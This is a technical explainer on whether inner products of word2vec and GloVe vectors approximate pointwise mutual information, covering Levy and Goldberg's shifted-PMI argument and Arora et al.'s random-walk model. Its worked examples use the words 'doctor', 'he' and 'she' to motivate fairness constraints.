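# Do inner products of word vectors measure pointwise mutual information? The Arora et al. account, its limits, and its use in fairness constraints

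## Word vectors, co-occurrence counts and pointwise mutual information

Word vectors, also called word embeddings, are lists of numbers that represent words, typically with 50 to 1,000 entries. A program learns them from a large body of text, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. The two best-known methods are word2vec, developed at Google in 2013, and GloVe (Global Vectors), developed at Stanford a year later. Both produce one fixed vector per word, so *bank* has the same vector beside *river* as beside *loan*. Current language models compute a new vector for a word in each sentence, and they have replaced word2vec and GloVe for most purposes. However, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained new GloVe vectors in *A New Pair of GloVes*, partly because the 2014 ones had no entry for *covid*. They see a continuing use for fixed vectors where data or computing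 power is scarce and in interpretability research.

The individual entries of a word vector have no clear meaning, so much of the theory is about the inner product of two vectors. A well-known claim is that this product approximates a simple statistic of the text, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. If this is right, a statement about vectors is also a statement about how often words occur together. One could then write the requirement that *doctor* be no more tied to *he* than to *she* as an equation between vectors.

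### Counting pairs

A corpus is the text that a program learns from, such as all of English Wikipedia or a few billion words of news. We pair each word in the corpus, called the central word, with every neighbour inside a context window, which is a fixed number of words to the left and right. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "tablespoon of apricot jam, a", with a window of two words on each side. The central word *apricot* forms four pairs, with *tablespoon*, *of*, *jam* and *a*. A co-occurrence table counts these pairs over the whole corpus, with a row for every central word and a column for every neighbour. In one such table from Wikipedia, *cherry* has *pie* as a neighbour 442 times and *computer* twice, while *digital* has *pie* five times and *computer* 1,670 times.

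Researchers must choose the size of the window themselves, and their choice changes the results. The nearest vectors to *Hogwarts* belong to other fictional schools when the window covers two words on each side, but to *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy* when it covers five. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, used ten words on each side and counted a neighbour *d* words away as 1/*d* of a pair. How often two words occur together therefore depends on both the corpus and the method of counting.

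An invented example, small enough to work by hand, will do for most purposes. Suppose a corpus yields 1,000,000 pairs, distributed like this:

| Central word | Neighbour *he* | Neighbour *she* | Any neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *doctor* | 40 | 10 | 1,000 |
| any word | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The totals count pairs and not occurrences. With five neighbours on each side, a hundred occurrences of *doctor* are enough for 1,000 pairs.

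Dividing the counts by a million turns them into probabilities. The joint probability p(doctor, he) is the share of all pairs that are *doctor* with *he*, which is 0.00004. The marginal probability of a word is its share of the pairs, whatever the other word is. This is 0.001 for *doctor*, 0.02 for *he* and 0.01 for *she*. The conditional probability p(doctor | he) is the share of *doctor* among the pairs that have *he* as the neighbour, which is 40 out of 20,000, or 0.002. For *she*, the share is 10 out of 10,000, or 0.001, so *doctor* is twice as probable near *he* as near *she*.

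The same table gives a different ratio if we condition on *doctor* instead of on the pronoun. Among pairs containing *doctor*, 4% have *he* and 1% have *she*, a ratio of four. Conditioning on the pronoun gives a ratio of two, and the extra factor of two arises because *he* is twice as common as *she* in the corpus. A rule of the form "*doctor* is as probable near *he* as near *she*" concerns the ratio of two, which doesn't depend on how common each pronoun is overall.

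### Pointwise mutual information

If *doctor* and *he* had nothing to do with each other, the probability of the pair would be the product of the two marginal probabilities, 0.001 × 0.02, which comes to 20 pairs in the million. The corpus has 40. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between what the corpus has and what independence predicts:

PMI(w, w′) = log ( p(w, w′) / ( p(w) p(w′) ) )

With natural logarithms, PMI(doctor, he) = ln 2 = 0.693. For *doctor* and *she*, we would expect ten pairs if the words were independent, and the corpus has ten, so PMI(doctor, she) = ln 1 = 0. PMI is positive when two words co-occur more often than expected by chance, zero when they co-occur as often as expected, and negative when they co-occur less often. If the corpus had five pairs of *doctor* and *she* instead of ten, their PMI would be −0.693.

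Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990), introduced PMI to linguistics as a tool for dictionary makers. In 15 million words of Associated Press news, they found *doctors* followed by *nurses* within a few words about 400 times as often as chance predicts, after correction for window size. That is a PMI of about 6 in natural logarithms, though Church and Hanks used base 2, so their figures are larger. They also recorded word order. In a later, larger sample, *man* came before *woman* 256 times and after it 56 times, and they described the biases in such counts as "ranging from sexism to syntax".

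PMI is convenient for comparing *he* with *she* because of a small piece of algebra. The joint probability p(w, w′) equals p(w | w′) p(w′), so PMI is also the logarithm of p(w | w′) / p(w). Subtract one PMI from another with the same *w*, and p(w) drops out:

PMI(doctor, he) − PMI(doctor, she) = log ( p(doctor | he) / p(doctor | she) )

In the example, the difference is 0.693 − 0 = ln (0.002 / 0.001). A difference of zero would mean that *doctor* is equally probable near both pronouns. Because the difference is a logarithm, an error of 0.1 in it changes the ratio by about 10%, while an error of 0.7 is as large as the entire difference in the example.

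PMI is unreliable when counts are small. If the corpus had held 15 pairs of *doctor* and *she* instead of ten, with the same totals, their PMI would have been 0.405 instead of 0, a large change for only five more pairs in a million. Church and Hanks ignored all pairs with a count of five or less for this reason. Negative values are even harder to establish. Two words that each occur ten times per million would co-occur by chance with a probability of one in ten billion, and a corpus of about ten million words is too small to show that they co-occur less often than that.

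When two words never co-occur, their joint probability is zero, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Pennington and colleagues put the share of zeros in a co-occurrence table at 75 to 95%, depending on the corpus and vocabulary. No two finite vectors have an inner product of minus infinity, so inner products cannot reproduce PMI for most pairs of words. Levy and Goldberg discuss the usual fixes in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014). Writing 0 for the missing pairs gives two common words that never co-occur a higher value than two common words that co-occur once, although it should be lower. Raising every negative value to 0 as well, which gives "positive PMI", removes this inconsistency but discards all information about words that co-occur less often than chance would predict.

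### Inner product, norm and cosine

To compute the inner product of two vectors, we multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 12 + 12 = 24. The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of its inner product with itself, and both of these vectors have norm 5. Dividing the inner product by the product of the norms gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, here 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Doubling every entry of one vector doubles the inner product but does not change the cosine.

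People mostly compare words by cosine, since the inner product favours long vectors. The PMI claim, however, is about the inner product. It could hardly be about the cosine, which is at most 1, because *doctors* and *nurses* have a PMI of about 6.

### What SGNS and GloVe do in training

Word2vec is a software package with several training methods, and most of the theory concerns one of them, skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS). *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced negative sampling to speed up training. The original skip-gram method predicts a word's neighbours by computing a probability for every word in the vocabulary, which is too slow when the vocabulary has hundreds of thousands of words.

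SGNS takes running text and keeps two vectors for each word: the *word vector* v(w), used when the word is the central word, and the *context vector* u(w), used when it is a neighbour. The vectors start out random, and training goes through the pairs in the corpus one at a time. The program adds *k* false pairs, called negative samples, to each real one by joining the central word to words drawn at random. If the real pair is *apricot* and *jam* and *k* is 2, the false pairs might join *apricot* to *matrix* and *Tolstoy*. The program computes the inner product v(apricot) · u(jam) and applies the logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result estimates the probability that the pair is real, so an inner product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The program then shifts the vectors slightly to raise the inner product for the real pair and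 lower it for the false ones, with bigger shifts where the estimate was further off.

Over the whole corpus, training maximises the sum, over all pairs (w, w′), of

N(w, w′) × { log σ( v(w) · u(w′) ) + k × E log σ( −v(w) · u(n) ) }

where N(w, w′) is the count of the pair and E stands for the average over random noise words *n*. Mikolov and colleagues recommended a *k* of 5 to 20 for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones. They drew the noise words in proportion to frequency raised to the power 3/4, which gives rare words a somewhat better chance, whereas Levy and Goldberg use plain frequencies in their analysis. Mikolov's group also dropped most occurrences of very common words before training. At their usual setting a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. Pronouns are common enough for this to bite, so the counts behind an SGNS vector for *he* are not quite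 the counts in the raw text.

GloVe works from the finished co-occurrence table. Pennington and colleagues started from ratios of conditional probabilities, the same kind of ratio as the one for *doctor*. In a corpus of six billion words, *solid* was 8.9 times as probable near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* was 0.085 times as probable. For *water* and *fashion*, which do not separate ice from steam, the ratios were 1.36 and 0.96. Pennington's group wanted differences between vectors to carry the logarithms of such ratios, and this led them to an objective that training minimises, the sum over all pairs of

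f( N(w, w′) ) × { v(w) · u(w′) + b(w) + b̃(w′) − log N(w, w′) }²

Here b(w) and b̃(w′) are bias terms, single numbers learned during training along with the vectors, one for each word in each role. They can absorb the effect of word frequency. For example, *he* has high counts with nearly every word because it is common, and its bias term can account for that without any change to its vector.

The weighting function f equals (N/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for larger ones. In the example, *doctor* with *he* would get a weight of 0.50 and *doctor* with *she* a weight of 0.18, so an error on the second count adds about a third as much to the objective as an equal error on the first. A count of zero gets a weight of zero. This avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but it also means that no term in the objective constrains the inner product for a pair of words that never occur together.

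People who download vectors often do not get both sets. Users of word2vec commonly discard the context vectors, and Pennington and colleagues add each word's two vectors because the sum does slightly better on tests. The inner product of two of these sums has four parts: v(w) · u(w′), u(w) · v(w′), v(w) · v(w′) and u(w) · u(w′). Only the first two combine a word vector with a context vector, and training fits only those products to the counts.

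### The claim

In its short form the claim is

v(w) · u(w′) ≈ PMI(w, w′)

Newell, Kenyon-Dean and Cheung (2019), in *Deconstructing and reconstructing word embedding algorithms*, state this relation for both methods, with log *k* subtracted for SGNS. Kenyon-Dean (2019), in *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form*, explains that the vectors are trained to predict how surprising it is to see two words together. Arora and colleagues derive another version from a model of how text is generated. Their version has a single vector per word and divides the inner product by the number of dimensions. Jurafsky and Martin give the statistic behind word2vec as positive PMI, which differs from PMI wherever PMI is negative.

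It is not obvious why any of this should be true, since PMI appears in neither objective and the vectors are far too small to store the table. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words gives a table of about 36 billion entries, but even with 1,000 dimensions the two sets of vectors contain only about 380 million numbers. Compressing the table that much should introduce considerable error, and *Notes on RAND-WALK*, a commentary on the Arora model, asks why the vectors work as well as they do despite it.

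Whether inner products can be used to write fairness rules also depends on how accurate the approximation is. If it were exact, giving v(doctor) the same inner product with u(he) as with u(she) would make *doctor* equally probable near both. But if the difference between the two inner products can be off by 0.7, the vectors could satisfy that rule while *doctor* remained twice as probable near *he*.

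## The first view: PMI is the target of training

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg collected all the terms in the SGNS objective that belong to a single pair of words and found that the best value for the pair's inner product is its PMI minus log *k*. Their derivation uses only the counts, the logistic function and some calculus, without any theory of how people write or what words mean.

### The best value for one pair

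Take *doctor* as the central word and *he* as the neighbour, and write x for the inner product v(doctor) · u(he). The pair comes up in training in two ways. The corpus contains it 40 times as a real pair, so N(w, w′) = 40. It also comes up as a false pair whenever the program draws *he* as a noise word for *doctor*. The program makes *k* draws for each of the 1,000 real pairs with *doctor* at the centre, and if it draws words by their plain frequency, 2% of the draws are *he*. The expected number of false pairs is therefore

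N⁻(w, w′) = k × N(w) × p(w′)

which is 100 when *k* is 5. The part of the objective that depends on x is

ℓ(x) = N log σ(x) + N⁻ log σ(−x)

or 40 log σ(x) + 100 log σ(−x) in the example. The first term rises with x and the second falls, so the best value lies where the two slopes balance. The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), which gives

ℓ′(x) = N σ(−x) − N⁻ σ(x)

This is zero when σ(x) / σ(−x) = N / N⁻. The left side is just e^x, so

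x = log ( N / N⁻ ) = log ( p(w, w′) / ( k p(w) p(w′) ) ) = PMI(w, w′) − log k

The second derivative is negative everywhere, so there is no other maximum. The result is the *shifted PMI* of the pair. For the two pronouns it comes out as follows:

| Pair | Real pairs | Expected false pairs | Target for x | σ(x) at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *doctor*, *he* | 40 | 100 | −0.916 | 2/7 |
| *doctor*, *she* | 10 | 50 | −1.609 | 1/6 |

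Subtracting log 5 = 1.609 from every PMI value makes both targets negative, even though *doctor* and *he* co-occur twice as often as chance predicts. The two targets still differ by 0.693, the same amount as the PMI values.

The last column gives the chance that a pair is real rather than sampled as noise. *Doctor* and *he* come up together 140 times in training, and 40 of these pairs are real, so the chance is 2/7. This differs from both p(doctor | he), which is 0.002, and p(he | doctor), which is 0.04. It also depends on *k*, and would be 2/3 with one noise word per real pair. The ratio of the two outputs is also wrong for our purposes, since 2/7 is 1.71 times 1/6 and the ratio we need is 2. To get a conditional probability from the inner product, we have to undo the shift and multiply by the word's frequency: p(doctor | he) = p(doctor) × k × e^x = 0.001 × 5 × 0.4 = 0.002.

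Part of the confusion is historical. The original skip-gram method models the probability of a neighbour given the central word, and Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, start from there. Negative sampling then replaces that objective with a different one, a step that *Statistical embedding* (2021) calls "slightly heuristic". Noise-contrastive estimation, a close relative of SGNS, does target a conditional probability. Levy and Goldberg derive log p(w | w′) − log *k* for it, which would be −7.82 for *doctor* and *he*.

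Pairs that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity. For them N is zero and only the term N⁻ log σ(−x) remains, which keeps increasing as x falls, but by less and less. Suppose a neighbour accounts for 0.2% of all pairs and never appears near *doctor*. The expected number of false pairs is ten, and they contribute −6.93 to the objective at x = 0 and −0.07 at x = −5, so lowering x any further gains almost nothing. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, call the penalty for settling for −5 "negligible". SGNS can therefore handle these pairs, but the argument predicts only that their inner products will be quite negative.

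### How the default settings change the target

The person running the program chooses *k*, the number of noise words, and this choice lowers the target by log *k*. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), in *What the Vec?*, regard the shift as an artefact and note that it is about as large as typical PMI values. Setting *k* to 1 removes the shift but makes the vectors worse because, as Levy and colleagues point out, more noise words also give a better estimate of what false pairs look like. Anyone who knows *k* can add log *k* back to the inner product after training, and *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) uses this sum as an estimator of PMI.

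The distribution of the noise words does more damage, since its effect differs from word to word. The derivation assumed plain frequencies, but the usual setting raises each count to the power 0.75 first. This replaces p(w′) in the formula by

p₀.₇₅(w′) = N(w′)^0.75 / (sum of N(n)^0.75 over all words n)

and the target becomes *smoothed PMI*, log ( p(w, w′) / ( p(w) p₀.₇₅(w′) ) ), again minus log *k*. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) states the general rule: the inner product models the ratio of p(w, w′) to p(w) times the noise probability, and the logarithm of this ratio is PMI only if the noise probability equals p(w′).

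Smoothing raises the targets for common neighbours and lowers them for rare ones. Levy and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a single chance co-occurrence gives a rare word a very high PMI. When they applied the same smoothing to ordinary PMI tables, scores on language tests rose by more than three points per task on average. But smoothing also changes comparisons between neighbours. In the example, *he* is twice as common as *she*, but after smoothing it is only 2^0.75 = 1.68 times as likely to be drawn as noise. The gap between *doctor*'s two targets therefore grows from 0.693 to 0.866. A fairness rule that compares the two pronouns would have to allow for this change.

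The effect of subsampling, the random removal of very common words, is harder to determine. *Improving Word Representations* (2019) gives the probability that a word with frequency *f* survives as √(t/f) + t/f, where *t* is usually between 0.00001 and 0.001. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025), subsampling multiplies the real and the false pairs by the same factor, which cancels in N / N⁻ and leaves the target unchanged.

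That works only if the noise words become rarer in the same proportion as the words in the text. If the program removes words from the text but still draws noise words by their original frequencies, *he* loses real pairs but keeps its false ones. At the lowest setting of *t*, with *he* at 2% of the text and *she* at 1%, the program keeps *he* at about 0.7 times the rate it keeps *she*. This would lower the target for *he* by about 0.35 relative to the target for *she*, shrinking the gap from 0.866 to about 0.5.

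The counts change too, because word2vec removes the subsampled words before it forms the windows, so words from further away become neighbours. Levy and colleagues call this "dirty" subsampling, and found that it performed about as well as a clean version that keeps the original windows. The software also picks a random window size for each central word, up to the maximum. With a maximum of five, this amounts to counting an adjacent word as a full pair, the next one as 4/5 of a pair, and so on down to 1/5. The target is therefore the PMI of a table of counts that few people compute. Inner products will differ from PMI based on a plain count of the same corpus even if training has worked perfectly.

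### GloVe and its bias terms

GloVe's objective is a sum of squared errors, so for any pair that occurs at all we can read off the best inner product directly:

v(w) · u(w′) = log N(w, w′) − b(w) − b̃(w′)

Compare this with PMI written in counts, where T is the total number of pairs:

PMI(w, w′) = log N(w, w′) − log N(w) − log N(w′) + log T

If each bias equalled the log frequency of its word, the inner product would be PMI minus log T. For *doctor* and *he*, this is 0.693 − 13.816 = −13.12. If each bias were smaller by half of log T, the inner product would equal PMI exactly. Either choice of biases would work for comparing *he* with *she*, because the constant is the same for both.

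However, the formula doesn't require the biases to take these values. If they were all zero, the best inner products for *doctor* would be ln 40 and ln 10, and the fit would still be perfect if the inner products could take these values. But their difference would now be ln 4, the log of the other ratio from the example, which conditions on *doctor* and also reflects how common each pronoun is. Whether a GloVe comparison measures the ratio of two or the ratio of four therefore depends on the values of the biases.

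For this reason Levy, Goldberg and Dagan say only that GloVe would be almost the same as factorising a shifted PMI table if its biases were fixed at the log frequencies. GloVe instead learns its biases. Jameel, Bouraoui and Schockaert (2018), in *Modeling Semantic Relatedness using Global Relation Vectors*, subtract the log frequencies from the learned biases and show that GloVe is exactly a weighted fit of the inner product *plus the leftover biases* to PMI. The remaining question is how large these leftover biases are, which can only be found by measuring them in trained models.

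Shi and Liu (2014), in *Linking GloVe with word2vec*, trained 300-dimensional vectors on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and compared the biases with the log frequencies during training. After 50 passes the two correlated well, and the correlation was stronger when the weighting function favoured frequent pairs less. Kenyon-Dean puts their correlation at about 0.8. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) cites this result and a similar one by Shazeer and colleagues (2016) as grounds for treating GloVe as an approximate fit to PMI minus log T.

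Kenyon-Dean, Newell and colleagues examined the biases after ten passes at the default settings on 5.4 billion words of news and Wikipedia, and found them very close to log ( N(w) / √T ), the values that make the constant disappear. They explain that PMI, over the pairs that do occur, is roughly normally distributed around a value just below zero, so the biases have little left to fit once they account for the word frequencies.

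This is decent evidence that GloVe's inner products resemble PMI for most words, but weaker evidence about any particular pair. With a correlation of 0.8, individual words can still fall far from the trend, and even a perfect correlation doesn't determine the slope. If the biases rose by only 0.9 for each unit of log frequency, the comparison of *he* with *she* would be off by 0.07. Kenyon-Dean and Newell's group show their result as a scatter plot and don't report the size of a typical residual.

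### Enough dimensions for every pair

The derivation assumed that training could set x for *doctor* and *he* independently of other pairs. But x is an inner product, and the vector for *doctor* is also used in the inner products with every other neighbour. When the vectors have few dimensions, these products constrain one another. For example, suppose each vector has a single entry, the products of *doctor* with *he* and *she* have reached their targets of −0.916 and −1.609, and the product of *nurse* with *he* has reached its target, also −1.609. The product of *nurse* with *she* must then be (−1.609)² / (−0.916) = −2.83, whatever the corpus contains. This value corresponds to *nurse* and *she* co-occurring at less than a third of the chance rate.

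More dimensions loosen the constraint, and Levy and Goldberg explicitly assume enough of them for "a perfect reconstruction". The number required is the *rank* of the table of targets, meaning the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Karkada and colleagues say that real training always uses fewer dimensions than this. From two billion words of Wikipedia, they built a table approximating PMI for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and 4,795 of its eigenvalues were zero or positive. The other 5,205 must be negative, so the rank is at least 5,205, while their vectors had 200 dimensions.

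Newell and colleagues describe their version of the derivation as "free of additional assumptions", which is true of one step. They write the derivative for a pair as the product of N + N⁻ and the gap between σ(x) and its value at the target, and this holds for any number of dimensions. But training adjusts vectors rather than separate inner products. Allen and colleagues show that, at the optimum for a single word's vector, the gaps for all its neighbours, each multiplied by N + N⁻ and by that neighbour's context vector, must sum to zero. With 300 dimensions and 50,000 neighbours, this gives 300 equations for 50,000 gaps, so most of the gaps can be far from zero as long as these weighted terms cancel.

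The factor N + N⁻ is 140 for *doctor* with *he* and 60 for *doctor* with *she*. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) identifies this factor as the weight that makes SGNS a weighted matrix factorisation. Levy and Goldberg had asserted that SGNS was one, but they did not write down the weight. When the vectors cannot match every target, they fit frequent pairs better. The section on the third view covers what the vectors then contain instead of PMI.

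### How close SGNS came to the optimum

Levy and Goldberg did measure how far real vectors fall short. They trained SGNS on 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, with two neighbours on each side and plain frequencies for the noise words, and compared the value of the objective with the value it would have if every inner product equalled its target. The gap, as a percentage of the best value, was:

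| Noise words per pair | 100 dimensions | 500 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.4% | 29.4% | 7.40% |
| 5 | 39.3% | 36.0% | 7.13% |
| 15 | 7.80% | 6.37% | 5.97% |

More dimensions narrow the gap, as expected from the argument, but the pattern is odd. With five noise words, the gap hardly changes between 100 and 500 dimensions and then drops sharply, while with 15 it is small throughout. Levy and Goldberg estimated the values from a sample of ten million real pairs, each matched with one false pair.

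These percentages are gaps in the objective, and a small gap can correspond to a large error in the inner products. In the example, the pair *doctor* and *he* contributes −83.8 to the objective at its target. This contribution becomes 7.13% worse if x is 0.62 above the target or 0.68 below it, which is nearly the whole difference between *he* and *she*. The real gap is surely not spread evenly over pairs, so this isn't an estimate of the typical error, but it does mean that a 7% gap doesn't prove the inner products are accurate.

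The table these figures come from also has a column that is hard to believe. Levy and Goldberg replaced the inner products with shifted positive PMI, which sets every negative target to 0, and report that the result came within 0.0001% of the optimum. But with five noise words, both of *doctor*'s targets are negative, and setting them to 0 makes their contributions to the objective 16% and 54% worse. The effect should be even worse for pairs that never co-occur. Perhaps the calculation handled empty cells differently. The SGNS figures don't depend on this, but I would not rely on their decimals.

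High scores on language tests also don't show that vectors are close to the optimum of the training objective. Levy and Goldberg compressed the shifted positive PMI table to 1,000 dimensions by singular value decomposition, a standard method that gives every cell equal weight. With *k* at 5, the result was 94.9% away from the best value of the objective, but it had the highest score of all on WordSim353, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.691, against 0.666 for the best SGNS vectors. On grammatical analogies such as *good* is to *best* as *smart* is to *smartest*, the best SGNS vectors did better, with 62.7% correct against 33.7% for the compressed table.

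## The second view: Arora et al. derive PMI from a random walk over topics

Levy and Goldberg's argument needs thousands of dimensions, but people train vectors with a few hundred. At that size the argument gives no reason to expect inner products to be near PMI, yet they roughly match it, and low-dimensional vectors do better in applications than very high-dimensional ones. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, set out to explain this. They needed a reason why a PMI table with tens of thousands of rows would be close to one that 300 dimensions can produce. That reason can't come from the training objective, which can be applied to any table of counts, so it has to lie in the text. They therefore wrote down a model of how text is generated and calculated what PMI would be if the model were true.

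### A topic that drifts

In the model, a text has a topic at every point, and the topic is a vector. Arora and colleagues call it the *discourse vector*, c. It has d dimensions, like the word vectors, and a length of 1, so it lies on the surface of a sphere. Each word w has a single fixed vector v(w), with no separate context vector. At each step the text gains one word, and the probability of word w is

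p(w | c) = exp( c · v(w) ) / Z(c)

Here Z(c) is the *partition function*, the sum of exp( c · v(w) ) over the vocabulary. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If c · v(doctor) is larger than c · v(violin) by 2, *doctor* is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as *violin* at that point. Then c moves a small distance and the model generates the next word. Words that suit the same topics end up near each other in the text because the topic barely changes from one word to the next.

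Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton had used the same rule for choosing words in 2007. Arora's group added the movement of c, along with assumptions definite enough to calculate with:

- Over a long text, c visits every direction equally often.
- In one step, c moves a distance of at most ε₂/√d, where ε₂ is a small number.
- Each word vector is a random scale s times a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The scale is about 1 on average and never exceeds a constant κ, which one should think of as something like 5.

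The scale has to vary because some words are far more common than others, and more common words have longer vectors. The directions have no pattern, a property called isotropy. This property requires far fewer dimensions than words. With 50,000 random vectors in 300 dimensions, every direction has plenty of words on all sides, but this fails if there are about as many dimensions as words. In Levy and Goldberg's argument, by contrast, extra dimensions can only help.

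With 300 dimensions and an ε₂ of 0.1, a step can be at most 0.0058 long, and a walk of independent steps of that size needs about 30,000 words to travel a distance of 1. Newspapers change the subject more often than that. Arora and colleagues therefore allow occasional big jumps, arguing that these hardly affect which words occur close together. This seems right. If one word in 200 started an unrelated topic, a pair of neighbouring words that co-occurs at twice the chance rate would still co-occur at 1.995 times the chance rate.

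The model does not account for word order. Two neighbouring words depend on almost the same c, so *man* before *woman* is as probable as *woman* before *man*. In the news text that Church and Hanks counted, the two orders were not equally common. Arora and colleagues mention that a word like *she* can determine whether the next word is *thinks* or *think*, but leave such effects to future work.

### Why the partition function hardly varies

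The awkward part of the formula for p(w | c) is the denominator. Z(c) depends on c through every word in the vocabulary, and averaging over c with such a sum in the denominator would normally be very difficult. The central lemma (Lemma 2.1) removes the problem by showing that Z(c) is close to one constant, Z, for almost every c:

(1 − ε_z) Z ≤ Z(c) ≤ (1 + ε_z) Z

For a vocabulary of n words, ε_z shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and the share of directions that break the rule shrinks faster than any inverse power of n.

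To see why, fix c and treat the word vectors as random. For a word with scale s, the inner product c · v(w) is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance s². The direction of c doesn't matter because a Gaussian vector has no preferred direction. The average of exp( c · v(w) ) is then exp(s²/2), so the expected value of Z(c) is n times the average of exp(s²/2), which doesn't depend on c. Z(c) still varies by chance, but this variation mostly averages out over a large vocabulary. If every word had a scale of 1 and there were 50,000 words, Z(c) would average about 82,400 with a standard deviation of about 480, or 0.6%.

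The usual inequalities for sums don't apply directly here, because the exponential of a normal variable occasionally takes very large values. Arora and colleagues therefore first restrict c · v(w) to between −½ log n and ½ log n, so that no word contributes more than √n to the sum. They then apply Bernstein's inequality and show separately that c · v(w) almost never falls outside this range.

I don't read the lemma as a guarantee for real vocabularies, because the variation in Z(c) grows very fast with the scale. With 50,000 words, a scale of 2 for every word gives a standard deviation of 3.3%, and a scale of 3 gives 40%. The proof avoids this problem by treating κ as a constant while n grows without limit. Its bound on the variance contains the factor exp(8κ²), which has 87 digits when κ is 5. For an actual set of vectors, how close Z(c) is to constant depends on how many of them are long,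 and one has to measure it. People who train related models had already found that they could often treat the partition function as a constant with little harm, and the lemma offers a plausible reason.

### From the walk to PMI

Take two adjacent words, w and w′, and call the discourse vectors behind them c and c′. Once we know c and c′, the words are independent, so the probability of the pair is the average of a product:

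p(w, w′) = E [ exp( c · v(w) ) / Z(c) × exp( c′ · v(w′) ) / Z(c′) ]

where E is the average over all positions of the walk. All association between words in the model comes from this average. *Doctor* and *nurse* co-occur because the same values of c favour both.

*Replacing the partition functions by Z* changes the result by a factor of about 1 ± 2ε_z for almost all c and c′, by the lemma. The factor exp( c · v(w) ) might be largest in exactly the exceptional directions, but even in this worst case, Arora and colleagues find that those directions contribute less than any power of 1/n. A typical pair has probability around 1/n², so this contribution is negligible when the vocabulary is large enough.

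*Replace c′ by c.* A word vector has length at most about κ√d, and the step from c to c′ has length at most ε₂/√d. The inner product c′ · v(w′) therefore differs from c · v(w′) by at most κε₂. The two exponentials now contain the same c and merge into one:

p(w, w′) ≈ (1/Z²) × E [ exp( c · (v(w) + v(w′)) ) ]

*Average over the sphere.* For any fixed vector x, the inner product c · x has mean 0 and variance ‖x‖²/d when c is equally likely to point in any direction, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. In high dimensions it is also close to normal. For a normal variable X with mean 0 and variance σ²,

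E [ exp X ] = exp(σ²/2)

The average is above exp(0) = 1 because the exponential gains more from high values than it loses from low ones. If X were simply +1 or −1 with equal chances, the average would be (2.72 + 0.37)/2 = 1.54. For a normal variable with σ = 1 it is e^0.5 = 1.65. Setting x = v(w) + v(w′) and taking logarithms gives the first half of the main theorem (Theorem 2.2):

log p(w, w′) = ‖v(w) + v(w′)‖² / 2d − 2 log Z ± ε

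Two words occur together often when their vectors point in similar directions, because the sum of the vectors is long, and rarely when the vectors point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

*Do the same for a single word.* Khalife, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021), in *Further results on latent discourse models and word embeddings*, write this step out. Sum p(w, w′) over all w′. For any c′ the probabilities of the second word add up to 1, which leaves the average of exp( c · v(w) ) / Z(c). The same two approximations then give

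log p(w) = ‖v(w)‖² / 2d − log Z ± ε

*Subtract.* PMI is log p(w, w′) − log p(w) − log p(w′). The terms with log Z cancel. The squared length of the sum is ‖v(w)‖² + ‖v(w′)‖² + 2 v(w) · v(w′), so the squared lengths cancel too, and

PMI(w, w′) = v(w) · v(w′) / d ± O(ε)

where O(ε) means an error of at most a constant times ε.

As an invented example, let d be 300 and Z be 100,000, and suppose *cherry* is one word in 10,000, *pie* is one in 20,000, and the two are neighbours 40 times in a billion. By chance, they would be neighbours five times in a billion.

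| | Squared length | Divided by 2d = 600 | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(cherry) | 1,382 | 2.303 | 10 | 10/Z = 0.0001 |
| v(pie) | 966 | 1.609 | 5 | 5/Z = 0.00005 |
| v(cherry) + v(pie) | 3,595 | 5.991 | 400 | 400/Z² = 0.00000004 |

PMI is 5.991 − 2.303 − 1.609 = 2.079, or log 8. The inner product is (3,595 − 1,382 − 966)/2, or about 624, and dividing it by 300 again gives 2.08. Tengyu Ma, one of the paper's authors, summarizes the result on his slides as "Norm determines frequency; spatial orientation determines 'meaning'".

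For a target word and two pronouns, the formula gives

log ( p(doctor | he) / p(doctor | she) ) = v(doctor) · ( v(he) − v(she) ) / d ± O(ε)

The left side is the quantity a fairness rule needs, and the right side contains a difference of inner products. With 300 dimensions, a ratio of two corresponds to a difference of 208. The formula assumes typical vector lengths of about √d, and vectors from other training methods can be much shorter, so anyone using it has to know the scale of their vectors.

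### What goes into ε

The error ε has three parts. Variation in the partition function contributes ε_z, which shrinks as the vocabulary size n grows. Using a normal variable for the average over the sphere adds roughly 1/d, ignoring logarithmic factors, which shrinks as the number of dimensions d grows. The movement of the topic adds a multiple of ε₂, which neither a larger vocabulary nor more dimensions reduces. Khalife and colleagues point out that this last part dominates when n and d are large.

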